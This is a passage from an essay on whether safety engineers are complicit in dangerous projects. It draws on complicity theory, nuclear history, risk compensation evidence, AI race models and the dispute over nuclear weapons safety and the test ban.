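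This suggests that a safety engineer can coherently say she is there to prevent harm if her job allows her to recommend against releasing the product at all, and managers sometimes follow such advice. If she may only advise on how to release it, that claim is much harder to defend.

*On Complicity and Compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2013) holds that you are complicit if you voluntarily contribute to somebody else's wrong and know, or ought to know, that you are doing so, even if you don't intend to take part in it. The book begins with a question that a young soldier in a war-torn country asked Chiara Lepora, a doctor with the aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières. According to Hugo Slim's review of the book, the soldier asked whether he should use condoms when he committed rape. She said yes, and later asked herself whether that made her complicit in any rape he went on to commit.

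She and the philosopher Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree, and think that it is sometimes the right choice. They calculate blame from four factors, in a formula that *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives in symbols. In words, it is:

blame = (responsibility × badness of the wrong × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on how freely a person acted and how much they knew. A bank teller who hands over money at gunpoint scores zero for responsibility, so his blame is also zero. The scales are arbitrary, but invented numbers can show how the formula works. Suppose a project scores 100 for badness, and a safety engineer has full responsibility (1), makes a small contribution (0.05) and shares none of the project's purpose (0). Her blame is 5. A colleague who contributes as much but wants to see the weapon used, and scores 20 for shared purpose,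 gets 25. The engineer's opposition greatly reduces her blame but doesn't remove it.

One part of the contribution score is what Lepora and Goodin call centrality, the proportion of the ways the wrong might come about, weighted by probability, in which your contribution is necessary. If the project needs the engineer in only a tenth of those weighted cases, her centrality is 0.1. Being replaceable therefore reduces her blame on their account but not on Kutz's. The two sides may be a little closer in practice, since Kutz accepts in *Causeless complicity* (2007) that an accomplice in criminal law must do something that at least could have contributed to the crime.

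Stricter safety rules can make a safety engineer more complicit in a wrongful project, because they make her work more central to it. A company that doesn't have to make its product safe can go ahead without its safety engineers, so they contribute little to the release. But if a regulator refuses to license the product until somebody proves that it is safe, the engineer who writes the proof becomes essential, which also gives her more power to stop the project.

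All this assumes that the project is wrong, which doesn't follow from her wanting it banned. She might want a treaty that stops everyone, yet think it isn't wrong for a careful company to continue while its rivals do. On that view there is no wrongdoing for her to be complicit in. George can't say this, because he objects to the weapons themselves.

### The Rwandan refugee camps

In about a hundred days from April 1994, Rwandan soldiers and militias led a genocide that killed between 500,000 and a million people, mostly from the Tutsi minority. As a Tutsi-led rebel force took over the country, more than two million people fled to camps in Zaire, Tanzania and Burundi. Many of the killers went with them. Lepora and Goodin describe how the defeated army frightened refugees with stories of revenge, took control of the camps and used the people in them as a human shield.

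Aid made this easier. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, distributed food using lists it had asked the camp leaders to compile. Those leaders came from the defeated army and could divert food to their own men. When the camps became more dangerous, UNHCR hired 300 people to keep order and let a camp leader choose them. But the refugees badly needed help. In July 1994, cholera killed tens of thousands of people at the Goma camp, which held 850,000. Some agencies eventually left because their aid was strengthening the killers, while others stayed to keep refugees alive.

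It is hard to condemn the agencies that stayed under Kutz's principle, because their staff were trying to treat the sick and weren't doing their part in the army's plan. Lepora and Goodin still call the agencies complicit, because they knew, or should have known, that the army would take a share of what they brought. Their staff sometimes described the work narrowly, as Miriam did. The nurse Christine Pliche said, "I close my eyes and I treat people." Lepora and Goodin think an organisation with years of experience and a view of the whole camp can't say the same.

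They blame the organisers of the camps most, for letting armed men settle among civilians at the start. International law required the organisers to keep the two groups apart, and if they had, the army couldn't have used the camps as it did. Separating the groups later was practically impossible. The agencies that supplied food and water during the epidemic contributed less. Their supplies were essential to the army only if it diverted them and couldn't have managed without them.

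Lepora and Goodin conclude that the agencies were right to provide medical help at the height of the epidemic, even though it made them complicit. They reject the idea that the agencies should have stayed away to preserve their own moral integrity. They think an agency should refuse to help in other cases, where the harm it contributes to would outweigh the good it does.

That is hard to judge for the two years that followed. Doctors can count the patients they treat this week, but a stronger army may kill people much later and somewhere else, so the harm of staying is easy to underestimate. Agencies could also have spoken out while they stayed, though they might have risked losing access. According to Lepora and Goodin, most of them didn't even express disapproval.

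A safety engineer at an AI company or weapons laboratory has a weaker excuse than a doctor in Goma. The doctor gave refugees something they needed anyway, and the army took advantage of it, whereas the engineer gives the project's leaders something they want, and the people she protects might not have been in danger if the leaders had stopped. She is more like the doctor when she protects people from a technology that already exists and that her employer can't remove.

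### Rotblat leaves, Bethe returns

The physicist Joseph Rotblat first understood the possible power of nuclear fission in 1939. He feared that somebody would build a bomb, but "the thought that I would do it did not occur," he wrote in an article quoted by The Independent. He later joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the atomic bomb, because he believed the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one.

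Rotblat was soon unhappy working on the bomb. In an account reprinted in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he said he could see from the beginning that his presence "was not really justified", but he stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut. Late in 1944 he learned that they had given up long before, and he resigned and went back to England. He had also been troubled by a general's chance remark that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union.

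Holdren's *Retrospective* calls Rotblat the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds. Almost nobody knew why he left at the time. American security officials had a thick file accusing him of spying, and *Rotblat* (2009), a page on the history of the Pugwash disarmament movement, notes that they forbade him to tell his colleagues his reasons. His refusal therefore couldn't influence them in the way Glover described. Glover also thought that a refusal brings freedom, which Rotblat later used to campaign against nuclear weapons for decades. He shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Pugwash in 1995.

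Hans Bethe, who ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos during World War II, opposed developing the hydrogen bomb and, according to the Arms Control Association, tried to show that nobody could build one. After Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design in 1951, Bethe led the theoretical work on it. He later explained that "somebody else would" do the work if he didn't, and that he "might still be a force for disarmament" by staying around Los Alamos. He added, "But sometimes I wish I were more consistent an idealist."

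He also had a reason that didn't depend on being replaceable. According to the encyclopedia entry *Bethe, Hans*, once the design existed he believed that the United States had to build the bomb before the Soviet Union did. To that extent he shared the project's purpose, which would count against him under Lepora and Goodin's formula if the project was wrong. He came to think that it was, and in 1983 he said of the bomb, "It should not have been done."

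Safety engineers give some of the same reasons for joining a project that Rotblat and Bethe gave, though neither man was making a bomb safer. Rotblat joined because Germany might build a bomb, so when he learned that it wouldn't, he knew he should leave. Bethe argued that somebody else would do the work if he didn't. That argument gave him no similar reason to leave, because a well-funded laboratory can nearly always find somebody.

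Los Alamos was able to replace Edward Teller when he turned down a task, but the replacement had consequences that nobody there foresaw. In *Comments on The History of the H-Bomb*, Hans Bethe recalled that Teller declined to lead the group calculating the implosion for the wartime bomb. Partly for that reason, the laboratory brought in British scientists to do the work, including Klaus Fuchs, who turned out to be passing secrets to the Soviet Union.

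When the war ended, many scientists left at once. Bethe's old division shrank from more than thirty scientists to eight in 1946, and he described the laboratory that year as very weak. Most left to teach, study or return to open research, not in protest, and few saw an urgent need for weapons work in peacetime. Many came back, at least part-time, after the Soviet Union rejected international control of atomic energy, and by 1954 the division had more than fifty scientists. For a few years, though, so many people had left that the laboratory couldn't replace them.

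Bethe's colleagues had stopped working on weapons by going home. In 1995, fifty years after Hiroshima, he asked scientists to stop deliberately. His letter to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quoted by Today in Science History, called on them to stop developing and manufacturing nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

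## When does making a technology safer increase total harm?

An engineer can hold consistent views, carry little of the blame for a project and still add to the harm she wants to prevent. If she makes a technology safer, people may use it more, or more recklessly, until the added risk cancels out the protection. Lawmakers may also see less reason to ban it.

### A small model of the trade-off

A simple model, made up for illustration, shows how these effects combine. Let p be the chance of a ban, q the amount of use if there is no ban, and h the average harm per use. If a ban would stop all use, then:

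expected harm = (1 − p) × q × h

"Use" has a broad meaning in this formula. Driving the same road faster counts as more use because the motorist takes more risk.

Now suppose safety work cuts the harm per use by a share s, raises use by a share a and lowers the chance of a ban by d. It multiplies expected harm by:

(1 − s) × (1 + a) × (1 − p + d) ÷ (1 − p)

Take safety work that makes each use 30 percent less harmful and leads to 15 percent more use. Leaving the ban aside, it multiplies harm by 0.7 × 1.15, or 0.805, which is a cut of almost a fifth. The ban can reverse that result:

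| | Ban unlikely | Ban within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a ban without the safety work | 20% | 50% |
| Chance of a ban with it | 10% | 30% |
| Harm is multiplied by | 0.91 | 1.13 |
| Loss of ban probability at which harm stays the same | 19 points | 12 points |

The last row comes from setting the whole factor equal to 1, which gives d = (1 − p) × (1 ÷ 0.805 − 1), or about 0.24 × (1 − p).

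If a ban has a 20 percent chance, the safety work raises expected harm only if it eliminates almost all of that chance. If the chance is below 19.5 percent, the work can't raise expected harm at all. Even if it made a ban impossible, the safer version would do 80.5 percent of the old harm, which is less than the expected harm of keeping the old version with a small chance of a ban.

The objection to safety work gets stronger as a ban becomes more likely, partly because there is more to lose. Each percentage point taken off the chance of a ban also matters more. Raising the chance of continued use from 80 to 90 percent increases it by an eighth, while raising it from 20 to 30 percent increases it by half. If a ban is 90 percent likely, lowering that chance by 2.4 percentage points is enough to cancel the benefit of the safety work.

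An engineer's influence on politics may be tiny, but her influence on safety may be tiny too, so she still has to compare them. For small changes, her work reduces expected harm only if d < (1 − p) × (s − a), where d is how much it lowers the chance of a ban, p is the chance of a ban without it, s is the fraction by which it cuts harm per use, and a is the fraction by which it increases use. Suppose she cuts harm per use by 0.1%, and increased use offsets half of that. If a ban would otherwise have a 50% chance, she does net harm if she lowers that chance by more than 0.025 percentage points. Nobody can measure an effect that small, so in practice she has to estimate the combined effect of safety work like hers.

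The model counts only harm. Extra use usually benefits somebody, and a person who is unsure about a ban should count that as well.

### Warnings, leaky bans and catastrophes

Safety work that exposes danger can make a ban more likely, which makes d negative. Suppose inspectors publish a fault they can't fix, and the chance of a ban rises from 20 to 30 percent. Expected harm falls by an eighth, although the technology is no safer.

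Some use may also continue illegally under a ban. Suppose a fifth of it does, and illegal users respond to the safer design like everyone else. If the ban starts with a 50 percent chance of being enacted, safety work then raises expected harm by 2 percent instead of 13 percent. If more than a quarter of use would continue, safety work lowers expected harm. This is because a ban that stops less use prevents less harm, so making it less likely adds less harm, and the safety work still protects people who use the technology under the ban. Even if illegal users ignored the safer design, safety work would reduce expected harm once about a third of use continued.

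The model fails for a technology that could cause extinction, because extinction can happen only once. Suppose that without a ban, developers would release 100 systems, each with a 5 percent chance of causing extinction. The chance that at least one does is 99.4 percent. If safety work cuts the risk to 3.5 percent per system but developers release 115 systems, the chance is still 98.3 percent. Safety work that reduced ordinary harm by almost a fifth now reduces the risk of extinction by only about one percentage point. If it also lowers the chance of a ban from 50 to 30 percent, the overall risk of extinction rises from about 50 to 69 percent.

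Safety work does delay the first catastrophe in this example, on average from the 20th system to the 29th. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly treats extinction as a hazard that can strike at any time while the risk is above zero. It describes earlier work by the economists Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell in which people notice the growing danger, spend more on safety and eventually bring the risk down, unless something such as a lack of coordination stops them. The delay therefore helps most if people use it to reach an agreement or to push the risk per system close to zero.

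When each system's risk is tiny, the total harm is almost equal to the sum of the harms expected from each system, so the simple model applies again. Someone who expects a single AI catastrophe to be nearly certain without a ban has much more reason to protect the ban than someone who expects many limited accidents.

### How much safety do people give back?

In the model, *a* stands for risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a safety measure has made each act less dangerous. If the measure cuts harm per use by a fraction *s*, use has to rise by s ÷ (1 − s) to cancel the gain. A 30 percent cut is canceled by 43 percent more use, and a 90 percent cut by ten times the original use. *Benefit of COVID-19 vaccination accounting for potential risk compensation* raised the worry that vaccinated people would expose themselves more. Some of the vaccines had reduced documented infections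 by more than 90 percent in trials, so by this formula people would have needed more than ten times their old exposure to face the same risk of infection as before.

Most of the evidence concerns cars. In 1966, American regulators issued the first rules that required seat belts and other safety devices in all vehicles. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20 percent higher without these devices. In *The effects of automobile safety regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that drivers had offset this gain almost completely. The rules seemed to have saved some people inside cars, but more pedestrians had died and more nonfatal accidents had occurred.

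Critics soon questioned Peltzman's data. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* objected that he had included deaths the rules couldn't affect, such as those of motorcyclists. After correcting for this, it found that regulation had reduced deaths and left pedestrian deaths unchanged. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the original model with richer data and found little or no offset. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, did find some offset, but the engineering benefits seemed to be much larger.

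Seat belt laws provide a better test, because American states passed them at different times. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that belts saved significantly fewer lives than the government's road safety agency assumed, but found no significant evidence that drivers became more reckless. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated that analysis, extended it to 2019, and found that laws letting police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt cut deaths among people in vehicles by 5 to 9 percent.

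If belted drivers had taken more risks, more pedestrians and cyclists should have died, but most of the estimates by Anderson and colleagues show no such increase. The main exception came in estimates that gave populous states more weight. In three out of four of these, deaths outside the car rose after a state moved from a weaker belt law to a stronger one. The benefit to people in vehicles didn't wear off, as it might have if drivers needed years to get used to feeling safer. Deaths in vehicles were about 5 percent lower in the year a strong law began and almost 9 percent lower after four or more years.

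The main modern evidence for a large offset on ordinary roads is *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006), which followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996. During that time, about 270 switched to a car with an airbag and about as many to one with antilock brakes. Engineers had predicted that airbags would cut the chance of injury by 20 percent. The researchers found no significant effect of either device on collisions or injuries, and concluded that drivers had traded the added safety for faster trips.

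The data are too weak to support that conclusion. Only 32 accidents in the sample involved even a possible injury, so a real 20 percent reduction could easily have gone undetected. Also, airbags don't prevent collisions, so owners who drove more recklessly should have crashed more often, but there was no significant sign that they did.

According to *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and the safety changes of 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Racing drivers gain more from going slightly faster than ordinary motorists do, since it may win them the race rather than just get them home two minutes earlier.

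Peltzman later called his 1975 paper "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He noted that his critics accept that people respond to safety measures and dispute only how much. On ordinary roads, the response seems to be small. In the model above, the 15 percent rise in use cancels about a third of the safety gain, which is a larger offset than most seat belt research finds but far smaller than the one in Formula One.

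### A developer that decides how far to go

Whether AI companies behave more like motorists or racing drivers depends partly on how much the fear of accidents holds them back. *Notes on risk compensation* models this with a single developer and no rivals. Other people do an amount S of safety work. The developer then chooses a level of capability C, where C = 0 is the most capable system that carries no risk of catastrophe. The chance of survival is e^(−C/S), so it falls with capability and rises with safety work. The developer gets C + k if everyone survives and nothing otherwise, where k is how much better life without the system is than a catastrophe.

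Suppose a developer chooses capability C to maximise (C + k) × e^(−C/S), where S is the amount of safety work, e^(−C/S) is the chance of survival, and k is the developer's payoff at zero capability. The best choice is C = S − k, or zero if that is negative. When k is zero, the chance of survival is about 37 percent however much safety work anyone does, because the developer raises capability in proportion to it. When k is positive, more safety work makes a catastrophe more likely once S exceeds k.

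This result is less strange than it looks. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly and hardly anyone would die in crashes. Safety work first made flying safe enough to be worth the risk, and the number of crashes went up. Later improvements brought the risk down again, because there are only so many passengers and so much to gain from flying carelessly. The following figures apply the formula with k = 1, first with no limit on capability and then with a limit of 3:

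| Safety work S | Survival, no limit | Survival, capability limited to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 47% | 47% |
| 8 | 42% | 69% |
| 30 | 38% | 90% |

Safety work reduces total harm once the developer has nothing more to gain from taking risks. A legal cap on capability would remove that incentive just as a natural limit would, so a partial ban could make safety work more useful.

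*Notes on risk compensation* expects extra risk-taking to offset only part of the safety gain in most real cases, partly because developers take time to respond. It recommends improving the safety of systems that companies will release anyway, and taking more care with work that would mainly make it acceptable to release a much more powerful system. Tests that show a developer it has underestimated the danger should also cause less compensation, since they give the developer a reason to hold back.

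A reader of the essay objected that AI companies weren't holding back much for safety, so safety work couldn't make them much less cautious. If they are already going as fast as they can, safety work reduces risk. The author largely agreed about the present but thought this could change as systems became more dangerous. The objection is a good one, and it oddly implies that safety work is least likely to backfire at the companies that care least about safety.

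### Racing teams

Competition gives a developer another reason to trade safety for speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the earliest models of an AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precautions between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus precautions wins. If the winner's precautions are at 0.5, its AI has a 50% chance of causing a disaster and otherwise works.

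A team's enmity, e, is how much it minds a rival's success. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Suppose the teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that takes slightly fewer precautions is more likely to win, but it is also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. With n teams, these effects balance when:

precautions = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

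For μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. If the two teams disliked each other half as much, they would take full precautions and the risk would be zero. Surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous. If each of the two hostile teams knows its own capability, or both teams' capabilities, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent.

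Armstrong and colleagues don't include safety research in their model, but it is easy to add, and the result depends on what the research achieves. If it halves the speed that a team loses by taking precautions, the two hostile teams both take full precautions and the risk falls from 50 percent to zero. If it instead makes every shortcut 30 percent less dangerous, while precautions slow a team down as much as before, the risk rises to 65 percent. This is because shortcuts are now safer but still save just as much time, so the teams cut their precautions from 0.5 to about 0.07.

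Robert Trager and his co-authors studied this second type of research in more detail. Modeling Cooperation, the group that turned their model into an interactive tool, describes a hypothetical case in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*. Researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company about it, yet a few years later the systems on the market are as risky as before. The companies could have released equally capable systems with less risk, but they released more capable ones to beat their rivals.

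The exception is a company that has reached a "performance boundary", where further gains in performance are too expensive. It doesn't trade the added safety for more performance, so the risk falls. Small safety improvements may therefore achieve nothing, while large ones help by pushing companies up to the boundary. Modeling Cooperation adds that a safety improvement could raise total risk, but only if it works at every level of performance and a particular rule decides who wins. The group considers this highly unlikely in practice. The 65 percent example above relies on assumptions like these, so it shows that safety research can backfire in a race but provides little evidence of how often it does.

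These models also assume that safety and performance compete. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) defines a "safety tax" as the percentage by which safety falls when performance rises by one percent, and allows it to be zero or negative. Buyers of self-driving cars, for example, want a car that drives well and doesn't crash, so a company can't gain much by trading one for the other.

Developers can also respond to other people's safety work by doing less of their own. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general AI system and specialists who adapt it for particular uses. Weak safety rules that apply only to the specialists can make the final product less safe, presumably because the first company leaves the safety work to them. Stronger rules for both can improve safety and performance together, because each can then rely on the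 other to do its share of the safety work.

### Newer models and the case for slowing down

Several models from 2026 are about why companies race. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and having more firms in the industry shifts resources towards speed. Past a critical market size, firms race even though they expect winning to leave them worse off. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates the pressure to race into impatience, danger that falls on others, and the contest for the prize. Making AI less dangerous doesn't address impatience or the contest for the prize.

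People may also care more about their place in the race than about the size of the risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), volunteers chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development in three versions of the experiment, each with a different maximum risk. Falling behind led them to choose unsafe development. If companies behave the same way, a safer technology won't make the leader much more reckless, but a rival that is losing may take risks however dangerous the technology is.

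Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two companies would slow down without a government forcing them to. They wrote the paper after Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for slower AI development and the heads of several rival companies voiced support. In their model, a safety threshold rises steadily as research advances. A company that crosses it exposes both companies to a disaster that would end all their future profits. Each company can race at full speed, pause, or keep pace with the threshold.

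The outcome depends on the hazard, meaning the rate at which disasters strike once a company has passed the threshold. In the simplest version this rate is constant. Let g be the speed of safety progress as a share of top development speed, α the rate at which a company's profit grows with its own capability, and β the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's. Then:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g) × (α − β), the companies can't keep up a permanent joint slowdown.
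- If the hazard is above (1 − g) × α, pacing is stable and a permanent race isn't.
- In between, either can happen, depending on what each expects of the other.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 1.1, above both limits, the companies have good reason to keep pace with safety. If safety work cuts the hazard by 60 percent, to 0.44, it falls below both limits and the companies race. They would slow down again if research made the threshold rise faster. At g = 0.8, the limits drop to 0.2 and 0.4, so a hazard of 0.44 is enough to sustain pacing.

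In this model, safety work can therefore make companies more or less likely to run ahead of safety research. Work that makes running ahead less dangerous encourages it. If the work instead speeds up safety research, waiting becomes less of a disadvantage, because a company that stays within the threshold can still move quickly. Real research may have both effects at once.

Knowing more about rivals helps in this model but increases the danger in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Teams in that earlier model choose their precautions once, so they can use the information only to judge how close the race is. Companies in the newer model can watch each other and resume racing if one cheats. A joint slowdown may collapse if a company can hide new systems for long enough before releasing them.

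Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety research advances at a fixed rate, whatever the companies do, and that a disaster costs a company only its own profits. If companies also cared about everyone else's losses, they would find it easier to slow down.

The model describes a voluntary slowdown rather than a ban, but it suggests one way safety work could make a ban less likely without changing public opinion. Companies that fear a disaster might support a rule that slows both them and their rivals, but they have less reason to support it as the danger shrinks.

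## Did nuclear weapons safety work help or hinder a test ban?

In 1990, American officials began to argue that the country couldn't stop testing nuclear weapons because it needed the tests to make them safer. A test ban had been an American goal, at least officially, since the Eisenhower administration, and safety now became the main reason to delay it. The United States signed a test ban in 1996. The dispute during those six years is a rare chance to see how safety work and a campaign for a ban affect each other. But the ban covered only test explosions, and many of its supporters wanted to keep the weapons, so work that helped the ban could also have helped preserve the weapons.

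### How engineers make a warhead safer

On 24 January 1961, an American B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Three of its eight crew died. Each bomb was more than 200 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. One of them came down on its parachute and went through most of the steps that would have armed it in an attack. Parker Jones, a safety engineer at Sandia, the laboratory that designs the electrical parts of American warheads, reviewed the accident in 1969 and concluded that one simple low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.

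A typical warhead has a hollow plutonium core, called the pit, surrounded by chemical explosive. To cause a nuclear explosion, the explosive has to crush the pit evenly from all sides. In an accident, stray electricity might fire the detonators as if in an attack, which was the danger at Goldsboro. A crash or fire might also set off the explosive unevenly, which would scatter the plutonium without a nuclear explosion. This happened in 1966, when a B-52 carrying four bombs hit its refuelling tanker over Spain. The physicist Frank von Hippel (2019), in *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing*, recalls that 1,600 American servicemen spent almost three months cleaning up around the village of Palomares.

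Since 1968, American warheads have had to be "one-point safe", meaning that if the explosive detonates at any single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than that of four pounds of TNT must be below one in a million. If a design falls short, engineers can block the pit mechanically. Von Hippel's *Nuclear Warhead Safety and the CTB* gives the example of a neutron-absorbing wire that fills the hollow pit until shortly before the warhead reaches its target.

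Ray Kidder, a physicist at Lawrence Livermore, one of the two laboratories that design the nuclear parts of American warheads, described the other main safety features in a report to Congress, *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons* (1991). He put most weight on two. One is electrical isolation, which encloses the firing circuits in a barrier with two gates. The first gate opens only for a coded input, and the second only after motion like that of a real flight to a target. In an accident, each gate has less than a one in a thousand chance of opening, so if they fail independently, the chance that both open is below one in a million.

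The other is insensitive high explosive, which is much harder to set off by accident. Conventional explosive can detonate if it hits something at about 100 miles per hour, while the insensitive type must hit at 1,200 or more. The insensitive type holds about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so a warhead needs more of it and is larger and heavier. At the start of 1990, only a quarter of American warheads had it.

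A fire-resistant pit has a metal shell that can hold molten plutonium for several hours in a jet fuel fire. Burning rocket propellant is about twice as hot and could melt the shell. Coded locks stop anyone without the right code from arming the weapon, but they don't protect against accidents.

These features differ greatly in how many explosive tests engineers need before adding them to a warhead. The estimates below are Kidder's, except the one for coded locks, which are part of the electrical controls.

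| Safety feature | What it guards against | Explosive tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical isolation | Stray current firing the detonators | None |
| Coded lock | Use by someone without the code | None |
| Mechanical block in the pit | Nuclear yield after an accidental detonation | Few or none |
| Insensitive high explosive | Detonation in a crash or fire | About six per type of warhead |
| Fire-resistant pit | Plutonium escaping in a fuel fire | About three per type that already has insensitive explosive |
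| Keeping plutonium apart from the explosive until arming | Both nuclear yield and scattered plutonium | A very large number |

A weapon's electrical parts are separate enough from its nuclear ones that engineers can replace them without affecting the nuclear explosion. The improvement that would have most reduced the danger at Goldsboro was electrical, so it needed no nuclear tests. Supporters of testing had a better case about scattered plutonium, because reducing that risk meant using a new explosive. This changes how the pit implodes, so Kidder counted it as essentially a new design.

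### Safety becomes the case for testing

Opponents of a test ban used other arguments before they turned to safety. According to von Hippel, from about 1961 to 1978 they mainly argued that the Soviet Union could hide small tests in huge underground caverns. When President Carter reopened negotiations, they argued that nobody could be sure old warheads would still work without testing them. Safety became the weapons laboratories' leading argument in 1990, as the Cold War ended.

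That February, the laboratories' directors told a congressional panel that they were worried about the safety of the arsenal. In May, the *Washington Post* ran a series of articles on the subject. In July, President George H. W. Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, wrote to Senator Edward Kennedy that the revelations "underscore the importance of testing" to find and correct weaknesses.

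The House Armed Services Committee had meanwhile asked Sidney Drell and two other physicists to investigate. Their December 1990 report suggested the danger was greater than officials had believed. Three-dimensional simulations of accidental detonations, made possible by faster computers, showed that older two-dimensional calculations had understated the risk of a nuclear explosion for some warheads. The panel wanted every bomb and cruise missile loaded onto an aircraft to have both insensitive explosive and a fire-resistant pit. It also asked for a thorough review of the Trident II submarine missile, whose warheads surround a rocket motor with propellant that can detonate.

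For supporters of a test ban, the most worrying recommendation was that the laboratories should "aggressively" study completely new designs that made safety the priority. One example was a warhead that kept its plutonium in a hardened container, away from the explosive, until just before it reached the target. Kidder thought developing such a weapon would take a very large number of tests.

Von Hippel, who wanted a test ban, thought the panel was driven partly by fear that an accident releasing a cloud of plutonium might turn the public against nuclear deterrence, much as accidents had helped turn it against nuclear power. If he was right, one purpose of making warheads safer was to keep them acceptable to the public. Critics of safety work usually suspect this motive. But the evidence here is an opponent's reading of the report, and the panel also had the obvious motive of preventing a disaster.

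### Ten tests or a hundred?

The two reports answered different questions. The Armed Services Committee had asked Drell's panel how to make warheads safer, and the panel didn't consider how many tests its advice would require or how those tests would affect arms control. The chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and other members of Congress who favoured a ban asked Kidder how much testing was needed for safety.

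In a short first reply in *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, Kidder wrote that the arsenal's safety needed improvement, but that this would not take significantly more tests than the "modest number" already required for weapons under development. Kennedy and his colleagues then asked for a fuller study to serve as an independent peer review of the Drell panel's report.

Kidder's fuller study, finished in July 1991, covered the warheads that the government planned to keep until at least 1995. Thirteen types lacked insensitive explosive, and seven more had it but lacked fire-resistant pits. Bringing them all up to the highest safety standard would take about 100 tests, with six for each of the thirteen and three for each of the seven.

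Many of those warheads were old, though, and the government already planned to retire them by 2000. If it retired them by 1995 instead, only three types would still lack insensitive explosive, all of them on long-range missiles. Replacing those three with new designs would take about 20 tests, and using existing warheads where possible would cut that to about 10. Kidder would have left older bombs without fire-resistant pits. He proposed that the military stop flying nuclear weapons in peacetime and keep them away from busy runways, because aircraft had been involved in 84 percent of the accidents he listed.

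Retiring old weapons and keeping others on the ground thus accounted for most of the difference between 100 tests and 10. Kidder also recommended finishing the safety work by 1996, so that safety concerns would not keep the United States from joining a test ban around then.

Two months later, Bush announced that he was withdrawing nuclear artillery shells and short-range missiles from service and taking bombers off alert, which removed many of the weapons with the worst safety features. In an update that December, Kidder estimated that 11 to 13 tests would be enough to upgrade all three remaining types of missile warhead, or three or four to upgrade only the land-based Minuteman III.

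Von Hippel thought the two reports largely agreed about the faults in existing warheads and the quick ways to reduce them. They disagreed about whether to start again with new designs. He attributed the disagreement to Kidder's belief that a test ban was an important goal, which the panel hadn't directly considered. Kidder's politics may have made him more willing to accept a lower standard of safety. But his report set out the standards, the assumptions and the number of tests for each option, so a reader who wanted safer weapons could see how many more tests they would require.

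Kidder's employer, Livermore, didn't share his view of testing. A few years earlier, when Congress asked Kidder whether old warheads would stay reliable without tests, Livermore had George Miller, an associate director, prepare a separate report on why the country needed nuclear tests.

### Fifteen tests allowed, none held

In 1992, Congress passed the Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell amendment. Bush signed it very reluctantly, according to von Hippel. The law suspended nuclear tests for nine months, then allowed up to 15 before 30 September 1996. It banned tests after that date unless another country tested.

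Safety tests were allowed only for adding a specific safety feature to an existing warhead. For a reliability test, the president had to certify that it was vital to national security. Up to three of the tests could be held jointly with Britain, which had no test site of its own.

The limit of 15 tests fell in the middle of Kidder's range of 10 to 20. It gave the laboratories enough tests for the work he had described, but they now had to name the feature each test was for.

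In the spring of 1993, they asked the new energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, to approve all 15 tests: six each for Livermore and Los Alamos, and three for Britain. O'Leary was a lawyer with no background in nuclear weapons. She said she needed to learn more first, which astonished her staff. She met the laboratories' directors together with several outsiders, including von Hippel, Drell and Kidder, who had by then retired from Livermore.

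The only new safety feature on the laboratories' list of proposed tests was insensitive explosive for submarine missiles, and the Navy had already vetoed it. The Navy had never had an accident that scattered plutonium, and it didn't want heavier warheads that would shorten the missiles' range. Most of the other tests were meant to check that each type of warhead still worked, to design sturdier replacements or to fill gaps in basic physics. The laboratories didn't seem to have specific doubts about the reliability of any weapon. Kidder and von Hippel told O'Leary that the technical case for the tests was weak.

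Drell wanted the tests to go ahead. As von Hippel remembers it, Drell thought the Senate would ratify a permanent test ban only if the laboratory directors supported it, so he was prepared to accept a few more tests first.

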